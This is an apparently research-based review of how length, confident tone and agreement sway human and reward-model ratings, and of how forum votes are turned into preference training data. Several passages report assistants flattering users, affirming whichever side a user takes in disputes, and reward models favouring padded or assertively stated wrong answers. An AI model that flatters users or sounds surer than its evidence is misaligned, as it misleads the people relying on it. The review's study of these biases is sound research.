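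The preference data fit this account. As the stakes of a user's claim rose from low to high, the gap in favour of agreement grew from 7.8% to 16.3% among Arena's visitors, who were real users. It shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were playing the part of users. People may find it harder to accept correction when the problem is their own. But the prompts, models and instructions also differed between the two groups, so the comparison isn't a proper test of this idea.

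Naveed and Fain also gave each version of their model 1,591 disputes, described once from each side. The ordinary version told both sides that they weren't in the wrong in 25% of the disputes, and the most agreeable version did so in 63%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test of eleven models, which affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. Each side sees only its own conversation and has good reason to rate it well, but on the Reddit forum, strangers outnumber the person telling the story. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed the storyteller in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided against the storyteller.

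Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks usually come from the person who asked, and they are the kind of short-term feedback that OpenAI blamed for making ChatGPT overly flattering. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined such clicks from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when a user's beliefs had actually become distorted, but well below average when the distortion had affected their value judgments or actions. One possible reason is that people are more likely to find out they were misled if they acted on bad advice than if they only came to believe something false.

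## Are longer reviews and answers rated higher because they are more useful?

A long review usually tells a shopper more than a short one, so people who vote for long reviews may be recognising useful ones. They may also be treating length as a sign of quality without checking what the extra words add. Length bias is only the part of the preference that the content doesn't justify, and votes alone don't show how large that part is.

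### How strong is the link in reviews?

Hu and Yang (2021), in *What makes online reviews helpful in tourism and hospitality?*, combined 86 results from 27 studies of reviews of businesses such as hotels and restaurants. Of the six features they examined, length correlated most strongly with helpfulness, at 0.218 on average. The reviewer's expertise came next at 0.064, followed by the review's age at 0.053 and the amount the reviewer disclosed in their profile at 0.036. The review's positivity and readability had no significant correlation with helpfulness.

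A correlation of 0.2 is weak. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with the other, so length accounts for about 5% of the differences in helpfulness between these reviews (0.218² = 0.048). Another way to picture it is to pick two reviews at random and bet that the longer one has the better helpfulness score. If length and helpfulness both follow a bell curve, the bet wins with probability:

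1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With r at 0.218, that is 57%. A bet on the more expert reviewer would win 52% of the time.

Noise in the votes makes the link between length and helpfulness look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in helpfulness scores came from small vote counts and other random factors, the correlation between length and readers' general opinion would be 0.218 / √0.5, or about 0.31. Length would still account for only about a tenth of the variation in that opinion.

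Across a wider range of products, the link is weaker still. *What makes a helpful online review?* (Wang, Wang and Yao, 2018) combined 191 results from 53 studies, including 62 results on length. The average correlation between length and helpfulness was 0.094. At that level, picking the longer of two reviews as the more helpful one would be right 53% of the time. But the correlations varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.13, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. If they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the studies would have found that longer reviews were less helpful.

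Hong, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the determinants of online review helpfulness*, also found a positive effect of length. They attribute most of the conflicting results to differences in how studies measured helpfulness and in the websites and product types they covered. The measure could easily affect the results for length, because a long review takes up more of the screen, so more people may notice it and vote. That would raise its count of helpful votes but not its helpfulness ratio.

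The correlation also seems to depend on the research method. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, the 48 results from econometric models had an average correlation of 0.06, while the 14 from other methods, such as experiments, averaged −0.05. Both figures are below the overall average of 0.094, so they must have been weighted differently from it. The overall average gives more weight to large studies, and a few very large ones probably raise it.

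### Does the type of product matter?

The best-known study of this question, Mudambi and Schuff (2010), covered 1,587 Amazon reviews of six products. It used a distinction from economics between search goods and experience goods. A shopper can judge a search good, such as a printer, largely from its specifications, but has to try an experience good, such as a music CD. Longer reviews were rated more helpful for both kinds of product, and length made more difference for search goods.

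*The Recipe for the Perfect Review?* (Scholz and Dorner, 2013) summarises Mudambi and Schuff's explanation for why longer reviews are generally rated more helpful, which is that shoppers feel more confident when they have more reasons for a decision and that more information makes an argument more persuasive. One plausible reason the effect differs between products is that extra words about a printer often add facts that apply to any buyer, while extra words about an album may only describe one person's taste.

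Later results conflict. In *Does the length of a review matter in perceived helpfulness?*, Jia, Shin and Jiao (2022) examined 1,200 Amazon reviews of 12 products and found that longer reviews were more helpful for products that people choose mainly by reasoning, such as washing machines and insect repellent, as opposed to perfume or snacks. That broadly agrees with Mudambi and Schuff. But Wang and colleagues found an average correlation between length and helpfulness of 0.04 for search goods and 0.11 for experience goods, although this difference passes only a loose statistical threshold. Hu and Yang found a stronger link than either of these averages for hotels and restaurants, which are also experience goods. Mudambi and Schuff's pattern may therefore not extend far beyond the products they chose.

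A straight-line correlation can also miss the point where reviews become too long. Amazon once advised reviewers to write 75 to 300 words. Scholz and Dorner noted that the evidence for this advice was unclear, since several studies had suggested that longer was simply better. But other studies cited by Wang and colleagues found that extra words stopped helping, or began to hurt, beyond a certain length.

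### Content, effort or experience

At least three things could explain why longer reviews get more votes. Longer reviews may contain more useful information. Readers may take length as a sign that the reviewer made an effort and can therefore be trusted. Or experienced reviewers may write longer reviews but get more votes because of their reputation, in which case length itself doesn't affect votes.

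An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time in the same review and showing the different versions to people at random:

| Change to the review | If content matters | If apparent effort matters | If reputation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add words but no information | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| Add information but no words | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Put an experienced reviewer's name on it | No gain | No gain | Gain |

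Nobody seems to have made all three comparisons with the same reviews, but existing studies give some clues.

Reputation, as researchers usually measure it, can explain only a small part of the link between length and helpfulness. If the two were related only because both depend on the reviewer's expertise, their correlation would equal the correlation between length and expertise multiplied by the correlation between expertise and helpfulness. The second correlation is 0.064 in Hu and Yang's analysis. Even if the most expert reviewers always wrote the longest reviews, expertise could therefore produce a correlation of at most 0.064, less than a third of the 0.218 they found between length and helpfulness. But badges and review counts are crude measures of what someone knows about a hotel, so real knowledge could explain more.

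Separating content from apparent effort is harder. Peng, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *How and When Review Length and Emotional Intensity Influence Review Helpfulness*, studied Epinions, a site where members rated reviews on a four-step scale and could publicly list the reviewers they trusted. Longer reviews got better ratings, but length made less difference when a review was hard to read. This supports the content explanation, because a difficult review still looks long, but its details help only readers who can follow them. Length also made less difference when many members trusted the reviewer, which Peng and colleagues expected because people check a trusted reviewer's arguments less closely. But readers may also use length to judge credibility when they can't rely on the reviewer's reputation. Wang and Kuchmaner (2024), in *Revisiting online reviews*, explore that possibility, treating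 length as a signal of the reviewer's honesty and social status.

*Short and sweet* (Wang, Zamudio and colleagues, 2023) examined length and richness of information separately in more than 37,000 reviews. When buyers disagreed about a product's quality, short reviews with rich information were the most helpful. When buyers agreed, neither length nor richness made a difference. If voters rewarded effort for its own sake, long reviews should have done better than short ones with equally rich information. Tsur and Rappoport's careful readers also preferred shorter book reviews to longer ones that had better helpfulness votes.

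*Are Longer and More Negative Online Reviews More Helpful?* (Zhang, Li and Kim, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants imagined shopping for sports shoes or a novel and read either long or short reviews. Participants rated the long reviews as more useful, but length had no effect on their intention to buy. This doesn't establish that length makes reviews look more useful than they are. The reviews were real ones from a shopping site, so the long ones also said different things. The experiment also measured usefulness by averaging responses to several statements, including "Reviews are detailed", and a long review would score well on that statement even if the details didn't help.

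### The gap in preference data

An AI assistant can write 500 words in seconds, so a long answer doesn't show effort. The writer's reputation can't explain a preference for length if the same model wrote both answers and the rater knows nothing about that model. The remaining explanations are that longer answers have better content, or that raters trust long texts out of a habit that works reasonably well with human writers.

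Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a recurring pattern in which reward models give longer answers higher scores and assistants become wordier after training. The studies they cite for this include one by Singhal and colleagues, first released in 2023.

The human choices used in such training don't necessarily show a large preference for length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed about 169,000 comparisons in a widely used dataset from Anthropic. The text containing the preferred answer averaged 956 characters and the text containing the rejected one averaged 940, a difference of fewer than three words. The medians were 739 and 716 characters.

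The percentage gap in length may be larger than it looks, because the averages that Oprea and Bâra report may include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both answers. The examples they print do include it. If the shared conversation took up 700 characters, the answers themselves would average 256 and 240 characters, a difference of nearly 7% instead of less than 2%. The dataset also includes both ordinary requests for help and requests that an assistant should probably refuse. If raters wanted full answers to ordinary requests and short refusals to the others, the two preferences would partly cancel out in the average.

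One of the printed examples shows why a longer answer may deserve a higher rating. A user says they feel much better when they get drunk. In the rejected answer, which is 20 words long, the assistant says it is glad the user is enjoying their alcohol and asks how they feel when they don't drink. The preferred answer is 50 words long, and most of the extra length is a suggestion to try deep breaths or mindfulness when stressed. A rater may have chosen it for that suggestion rather than for its length.

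Oprea and Bâra also tested how much length helps to predict raters' choices. A model that used only the text picked the preferred answer in 72% of pairs, and adding the answers' length as a separate input raised this to 75%. Measures of toxicity and of similarity to the user's prompt helped more, raising accuracy to 78% and 77% respectively. So removing all influence of length from a reward model may make it agree with human raters less often.

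That is a drawback if the raters had good reasons to want longer answers, as they might when a user asks for a detailed travel plan. But as with any taste that raters share, we can't tell from their choices alone how much of their preference for length is a mistake.

### What comparison sites adjust for

Length has a clearer effect on Arena's rankings. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for an answer's length and its number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. On difficult prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with the then-latest version of ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B up to third. These changes show that style had influenced the order, and Arena identified length as the style factor with the largest effect.

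The method adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + c × difference in length + similar terms for formatting)

Here r is the strength of each model, and c measures how much a difference in length changes the odds. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points. If A's usually longer answers contribute 0.25 of those points, its adjusted lead is 0.16, and the formula predicts that A would win 54% of the time if both models wrote equally long answers with the same formatting.

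Giving each model its own score accounts for the possibility that the best models are also the wordiest. The estimate of c depends largely on how the results between two models change as the difference in length between their answers changes. But the same model may write more on questions it knows more about, and the adjustment would then remove some of the credit it deserves for content. When Arena introduced a similar adjustment for positive tone, it acknowledged that tone might be related to an answer's quality in ways the analysis couldn't detect.

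Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a comparison site that also adjusts its rankings for length, as well as for formatting and how long an answer takes to load. Formatting needs its own adjustment because it can influence judgments separately from length. *From Lists to Emojis* found that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis as well as long answers.

Language models that act as judges may favour length more than people do. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares each assistant's answers with those of a fixed baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. This adjustment raised the correlation between the test's ranking and Arena's, which came from human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The judge had apparently been rewarding length more than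 Arena's voters did.

### Information and padding

Extra words can inform the reader or just fill space. If someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, "seven minutes" is a complete answer. Adding that an egg straight from the fridge needs another minute makes the answer more useful. Opening with a sentence about boiled eggs being a classic breakfast makes it slightly worse, because the reader has to get past it. The time for a hard yolk falls in between, since it is true but irrelevant to this reader.

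Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate these effects in language-model judges. They divided a judge's preference into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains, which they call information mass. In controlled experiments, length influenced the judges by changing the information mass, so some apparent length bias is a response to content, at least among language models. But a judge that always prefers more information would still choose the egg answer that adds the unwanted time for a hard yolk.

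People sometimes seem to prefer a fuller answer even when part of it is wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is worrying for anyone who trains an assistant on such ratings, but it isn't a clean test of length bias, because a very short answer may leave out what the user needs, and an otherwise complete answer with one small error could be more useful.

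Wu and Aji then had the language models and crowdworkers score answers separately on several qualities instead of giving each a single overall score. This made the language models' judgments of factual accuracy much better but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers may have missed the errors rather than knowingly chosen long answers over correct ones.

A fairer test keeps correctness the same and changes only the length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems in *One Bias After Another*. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then kept one correct answer and one incorrect one. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then wrote a wordier version of each correct answer, and these averaged 477 words. Five reward models scored the incorrect answers and both versions of the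 correct ones. A reward model with no length bias would score the short and long versions above the incorrect answer equally often.

None of the five models passed this test. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was long. It couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, so it was almost certainly rewarding the extra words. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and these models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer higher than a wordy correct one. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing long answers during training also made an assistant overconfident and less accurate.

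Even this test assumes that the long and short versions of a correct answer are equally good. A pupil stuck on fractions might want every step of the 477-word version, while a parent checking homework would probably prefer the short one. The test is still informative because neither would want a wrong answer.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models, but the same materials could be used with people. Raters could compare a correct answer with its padded version, ideally on questions where the extra words have no teaching value. Suppose they chose the padded version 53% of the time, but chose the longer answer 60% of the time in ordinary comparisons with a similar difference in length. Padding would then raise an answer's Bradley–Terry score by 0.12 points, and the full advantage of longer answers would be 0.41 points. About 30% of that advantage would be length bias, and the rest would come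 from whatever else longer answers tend to contain.

Such an experiment should also record how much of each answer people read. The raters in de Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking study often skipped the later parts of much shorter answers. A rater who stops halfway through a 477-word answer and still prefers it to a shorter one can't be rewarding information in the half they didn't read.

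## Does a confident tone pass for usefulness?

Starting an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but" can change how people judge it even though the facts stay the same, because people often take a confident tone as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Confidence bias is the part of this effect that the writer's knowledge doesn't justify.

### Why people listen to confident advisers

Trusting a confident person is often sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard about both places from her sister, and the other knows nothing about either. She will probably sound surer, and he would do well to follow her even if she gives no reason. This works because they both want a good meal and her confidence comes from evidence. It doesn't work with a used-car dealer who promises that a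 car will last another five years.

Pulford and colleagues tested this with pairs of students who picked a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a different police-style likeness of the suspect, and in most trials one likeness was good and the other was nearly useless. In a pilot study, people working alone with a good likeness chose the right face 73% of the time and were about 71% confident when they did. With a poor likeness, they nearly always chose a wrong face and were about 38% confident in it. Confidence was therefore a fair guide to who had the better evidence, and in the main experiment it helped the better-informed students persuade their partners. A later experiment found similar effects whether the pairs talked face to face or by instant message, so words alone seem to be enough to produce them.

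People also tend to trust overconfident advisers. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, which means that stocks given a 70% chance of rising did so about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the third, confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought an adviser had made.

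Suppose two advisers each call seven stocks out of ten correctly, but one claims to be 70% sure each time and the other 95%. Their calls are equally good, but a client who believed the second would risk far too much money on each call.

### Confidence in reviews

There is much less evidence on confidence in reviews than on length. Wang and colleagues could combine 62 results on length, while Hu and Yang's analysis of hotel and restaurant reviews didn't include certainty among its six features.

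In the closest experiments, which used a restaurant recommendation, Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, but experts were more persuasive when they expressed some doubt. If that were generally true, a confident tone would make an ordinary customer's review more persuasive and a food critic's less so.

Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated one of the original experiments with 1,018 people and didn't find this reversal. Certainty made the expert more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations and the non-expert by 0.10, though the 0.10 could easily be chance. When they extended the experiment to control for the reviewer's reasons for being certain or uncertain, certainty had an overall advantage of 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader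 of the certain version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the uncertain one about 57% of the time.

A hedged review such as "mine broke after a month, but I may have been unlucky" might persuade fewer people than a flat warning and still be more helpful to them. In a 2014 study of reviews of online sellers, Yin, Bond and Zhang found that readers considered anxious reviews more helpful than angry ones, apparently because they believed the anxious reviewers had put in more thought. Angry people usually sound surer of themselves than anxious people, so this result doesn't fit a general preference for certainty. But anger and anxiety differ in many other ways, so the comparison is little evidence of how readers judge an ordinary "probably".

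Readers also differ in how they respond to confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflect see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, including when the advisers predict how products will perform. This difference disappears when the situation seems highly certain. A reflective reader may therefore distrust a reviewer who is sure that a phone will last ten years, but not one who is sure that it has two cameras.

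On balance, certainty probably makes a review a little more persuasive. Whether it also gets the review more helpful votes is an open question.

### The same assistants in different tones

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the main experiment on confidence in ratings of AI answers. It first examines what an overall rating reflects. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misreporting information from the request lowered it much less.

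The researchers also planted some answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factually accurate, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The raters had probably formed a poor opinion of the whole answer and then found more faults in it.

For the second part, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 answers from five models. To vary the tone, they told the models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. For some answers they gave no such instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated quality, errors and tone without seeing the instructions. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there actually were.

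The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Errors reported by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest there. If every reported error was real, the crowdworkers caught 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones.

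These figures come from very few answers. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers was about 17 percentage points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. So tone probably affected the crowdworkers' judgments, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. It is also uncertain whether the models made more errors when they were assertive.

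The researchers weren't neutral judges, either, because they knew what they expected to find and would often have been able to tell from an answer's tone which instruction had produced it. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find regardless of tone.

The crowdworkers may instead have been no better at finding errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones. Someone who reads "I'm not sure about this" may suspect a mistake and report one without having found it, as the raters of the planted answers did when they reported factual errors that weren't there. The totals don't show whether the crowdworkers and researchers objected to the same answers. Under either explanation, hesitant answers get lower accuracy ratings than they deserve compared with assertive ones.

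Complex language didn't seem to hide mistakes the way an assertive tone did. Crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%.

### What the quality scores show

The correlation between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality score was 0.68. That is much higher than any correlation between length and helpfulness in studies of reviews, but it doesn't measure confidence bias.

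The researchers told the models in cautious mode to act as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, which changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model in its cautious mode replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. In its assertive mode it gave a recipe. A person who wanted sloe gin would rightly prefer the second answer whatever its tone. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Some of the correlation therefore reflects a real loss of usefulness.

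Another problem is that raters scored how assertive and persuasive each answer was on a single scale, labelled "persuasiveness". A well-argued answer is persuasive even if its tone is modest, so raters might have given an answer a high mark on this scale because they liked it. The correlation can't show whether assertiveness raised the quality scores or quality raised the assertiveness scores.

The average scores are more informative because the researchers controlled the instructions. Cautious answers got the worst quality ratings, while assertive answers scored only slightly better than ordinary ones. Raters seem to have penalised doubt more than they rewarded extra confidence, perhaps because the ordinary answers already sounded fairly sure.

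The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon 40B, are also very old by late-2026 standards. Current assistants make fewer obvious mistakes on tasks like these, and the mistakes that remain are probably harder for raters to find, which could make tone matter more. But a current model can express doubt about one step of a recipe and still provide the whole recipe, and raters may mind that kind of caution much less.

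### Does an assistant's tone match what it knows?

The restaurant example depends on the friend sounding confident only when she has good evidence. If an assistant sounds equally sure of everything, its tone is a poor guide to how good its evidence is.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, studied explanations that language models wrote about whether political statements were true. They compared how assertive the wording seemed to people with the model's internal certainty, an estimate of the probability the model assigned to its verdict. The two were only weakly correlated, and the wording was much too assertive when internal certainty was low.

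For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected 560 answers with different expressions of confidence in seven languages. For each answer, native speakers gave a range for how likely the AI seemed to think it was correct. The average range in English was 39% to 61%, and some people gave ranges for the same phrase that didn't overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than most of the others did, while Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. An assistant could therefore choose its words carefully and still mislead some users about how confident it is.

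Terranova and colleagues then tested how well different signs of confidence matched the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities matched best, but chat users don't normally see them. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number gave the worst match, and phrases such as "probably" did better. Training the models to follow instructions made their internal probabilities less reliable but made the confidence they expressed in words and numbers more reliable, so this training doesn't simply make assistants more overconfident.

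Reward models have their own preference for confident answers. Fein and colleagues, whose maths test found length biases in five of them, also had these models score answers with and without an opening phrase that expressed doubt. Ideally, a reward model that knows the subject would rank the four possible answers like this:

1. a correct answer stated directly
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
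4. a wrong answer stated directly

All five models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, reversing the correct order, and sometimes above a hedged correct one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

In another test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A good reward model would score the high-confidence version highest on questions where it could pick out the right answer, and the low-confidence version highest where it couldn't. The correlation between the top-scoring confidence level and the model's ability to pick out the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the worst.

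These results don't show where the preference came from. Human raters may have marked down hedged answers, as they did in the study by Hosking and colleagues. But hedges may also be more common in answers that are bad for other reasons. A reward model could then learn to penalise hedges even if no rater minded them. Either way, training an assistant with such a reward model would encourage it to drop its hedges.

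### When nobody can check

Confidence bias should be strongest when the person judging can't tell whether the answer is right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this with human advice in *Cheap talk and credibility*. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, suggested a ten-pound range and said how confident they were. Some advisers were always about 95% confident and others about 30%. Independently of their confidence, some were right about all five photographs and others wrong about all five.

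One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and another group never found out. At the end, they rated how credible the adviser was on a five-point scale:

| | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the adviser was right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| People learned the adviser was wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| People never found out | 3.54 | 3.20 |

An adviser's confidence backfired badly when people learned that the adviser was wrong, but it helped when they never found out. People who never found out also moved their estimates an average of 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's suggestion, compared with 60% for a hesitant one's. Whether the advice was correct made no difference to them, since they had no way to know.

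A third group could find out by giving up one ticket in a prize draw, but did so only 22% of the time. Of the people in this group, 35% checked a confident adviser at least once, compared with 53% for a hesitant one. So a confident tone can make people more likely to believe a mistake and less likely to check for it.

The ratings in the table give a rough idea of how much checking would be needed to make overconfidence a bad strategy. Let c be the chance that someone checks the advice and q the chance that it is right. The average gain in credibility from sounding confident is then:

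(1 − c) × 0.34 + c × (q × 0.14 − (1 − q) × 0.59)

For an adviser who is right half the time, this is positive until people check about 60% of the advice. For one who is right 90% of the time, it is positive even if they check everything. The calculation is only an illustration, because the advisers in the experiment were always right or always wrong, and the 0.14 could be due to chance. But people checked far less than 60% of the advice when checking cost them something.

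Checking claims takes paid raters time. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 per pair of answers to look for errors, and told them to use Google or Wikipedia. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes reading two answers, looking up their claims and considering seven kinds of error. The workers who only scored quality earned £0.30 a pair, which implies less than a minute and a half at the same rate. Their task was closer to a preference comparison, and nobody asked them to look anything up.

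Confidence bias should therefore be weaker for a sum or a short piece of code, which a rater can test, than for a claim about medieval trade, which could take hours to check. It should also be weaker among raters who know the subject. One result from Sharma and colleagues' study fits this prediction. Crowdworkers were less reliable at preferring a correction when the misconception was hard to recognise, but the study didn't vary tone separately.

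The comparison between crowdworkers and researchers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment also fits, but it is a weak test. The researchers took more care than the crowdworkers but weren't specialists in every topic the answers covered. They also recorded errors and didn't score quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether they too would have preferred the assertive answers. Knowing a subject might even create a different bias, if experts consider hedging a sign of competence in their field.

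Regular users of an assistant have an advantage over both groups because they can learn how far to trust its tone. In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Once people had evidence of how well a witness's confidence matched the facts, they judged the witness by that match instead of by confidence or accuracy alone. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* found that people followed a confident adviser's suggestion, but if the suggestion turned out to be bad, they lost more trust in that adviser than in one they had followed for seeming competent. If a user clicks thumbs-up before trying the recipe, the rating can't reflect whether the assistant's confidence was justified.

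Over time, a user may also notice that the assistant is more confident about some things than others. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that advisers could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more from one prediction to the next. An assistant that hedged only when it had reason to might gain trust in the same way. But a paid rater usually sees one pair of answers to one question, so a justified hedge looks like the answer of a model that knows less.

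## What happens when votes and user clicks become the training data?

Some reward models learn directly from forum votes. Votes appeal to developers because they are free and already exist in huge numbers, whereas paid comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. But anything that distorts the votes also distorts the training data, unless developers can filter it out.

### Stack Exchange scores

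Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe how researchers at Anthropic turned votes on Stack Exchange into preference pairs. They gave every answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. For each question, the researchers drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions that had no two answers with different scores, and ended up with 5.8 million training pairs.

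| Upvotes | Score | Score if the asker accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5–10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11–21 | 4 | 5 |
| 22–44 | 5 | 6 |

An answer with nine upvotes ties with one that has six, so many small leads that could be luck never become preferences. Acceptance by the asker counts about as much as doubling the votes. That seems sensible, because the asker is most likely to have tried the answer on the original problem, so acceptance is a better sign of whether the answer helped than a passing reader's vote.

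The rule doesn't adjust for an answer's age. Suppose two equally good answers each gain ten upvotes a year, and one is four years old while the other is one year old. They have 40 and 10 upvotes, so they score 5 and 3, and the older answer becomes the "better" one. The logarithm shrinks the 30-vote lead to two points, but this doesn't change the result, because the pair records only which score is higher.

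Askell and colleagues trained models on the votes after ordinary language training and before a final stage with a much smaller set of careful comparisons. This middle stage helped models learn more from those comparisons, even on unrelated tasks such as judging summaries. But models that learned only to predict which text had the better votes usually did worse than models that skipped the stage. The researchers suspected that these models had learned to rely on trivial features such as length. Training the models to imitate the better text at the same time solved the problem.

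In *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team later used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The team subtracted downvotes from upvotes and counted acceptance as one extra upvote, so the asker's opinion had no more weight than anyone else's. It didn't adjust for age either.

The results are still good evidence that these votes are useful. With more training data, the models became steadily better at spotting answers with planted factual errors and answers that were well written but off topic. The largest model also improved at picking correct answers in mathematics and code, but it was slow to learn from pairs where length was a misleading cue. Early in training, its accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then rose gradually on the pairs where voters had preferred the shorter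 answer and stayed about the same on the others.

The size of the vote gap mattered surprisingly little. Models trained on pairs with a gap of one or two votes did about as well overall as models trained on gaps of 11 or more. The larger gaps gave better results on one benchmark and worse results on another. If a big lead were a much surer sign of quality, models trained on those pairs should have done better. Age and exposure might explain why they didn't, since both can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in votes, but the team didn't test this.

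Herding may also do less damage here than expected. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) estimated voting biases in 120 Stack Exchange communities and found strong conformity in the mathematics communities. Yet a model that the Qwen team trained only on the mathematics forum did about as well as one trained on all the forums. This fits the idea that herding mostly adds noise, although the benchmarks might not detect everything the models learned from the votes.

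Votes from Quora and Reddit were less useful than votes from Stack Exchange. With 800,000 pairs from each source, a model trained on Stack Exchange predicted the choices of Arena's visitors 63% of the time, compared with 60% for Quora and 55% for Reddit. The preferred comment in each Reddit pair was simply the one with more votes, so some comments may have won because they were posted earlier.

### A rule against head starts

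The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, is also based on Reddit but accounts for when each comment was posted. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. A pair is included only if the higher-scoring comment was posted no earlier than the other. An earlier comment may have scored higher because more people saw it, but a later one had less time to collect votes. One line of the documentation reverses this rule, but the introduction and the data fields make the intended direction clear.

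Suppose 100 people an hour read a cooking question for ten hours, and everyone reads all the comments posted so far:

| Comment | Posted after | Readers | Share who upvote it | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent answer | 0 hours | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Better answer | 5 hours | 500 | 8% | 40 |
| Joke | 6 hours | 400 | 15% | 60 |

Comparing scores alone would rank the decent answer above the better one, because twice as many people saw it. The time rule drops that pair and keeps the two in which the joke wins, because the joke was posted last and still got the most votes. A model trained on this page would therefore learn only that the joke beats both answers. The rule removes the advantage of being posted earlier, but readers' taste for jokes still affects the data, as would any shared taste for length or confidence.

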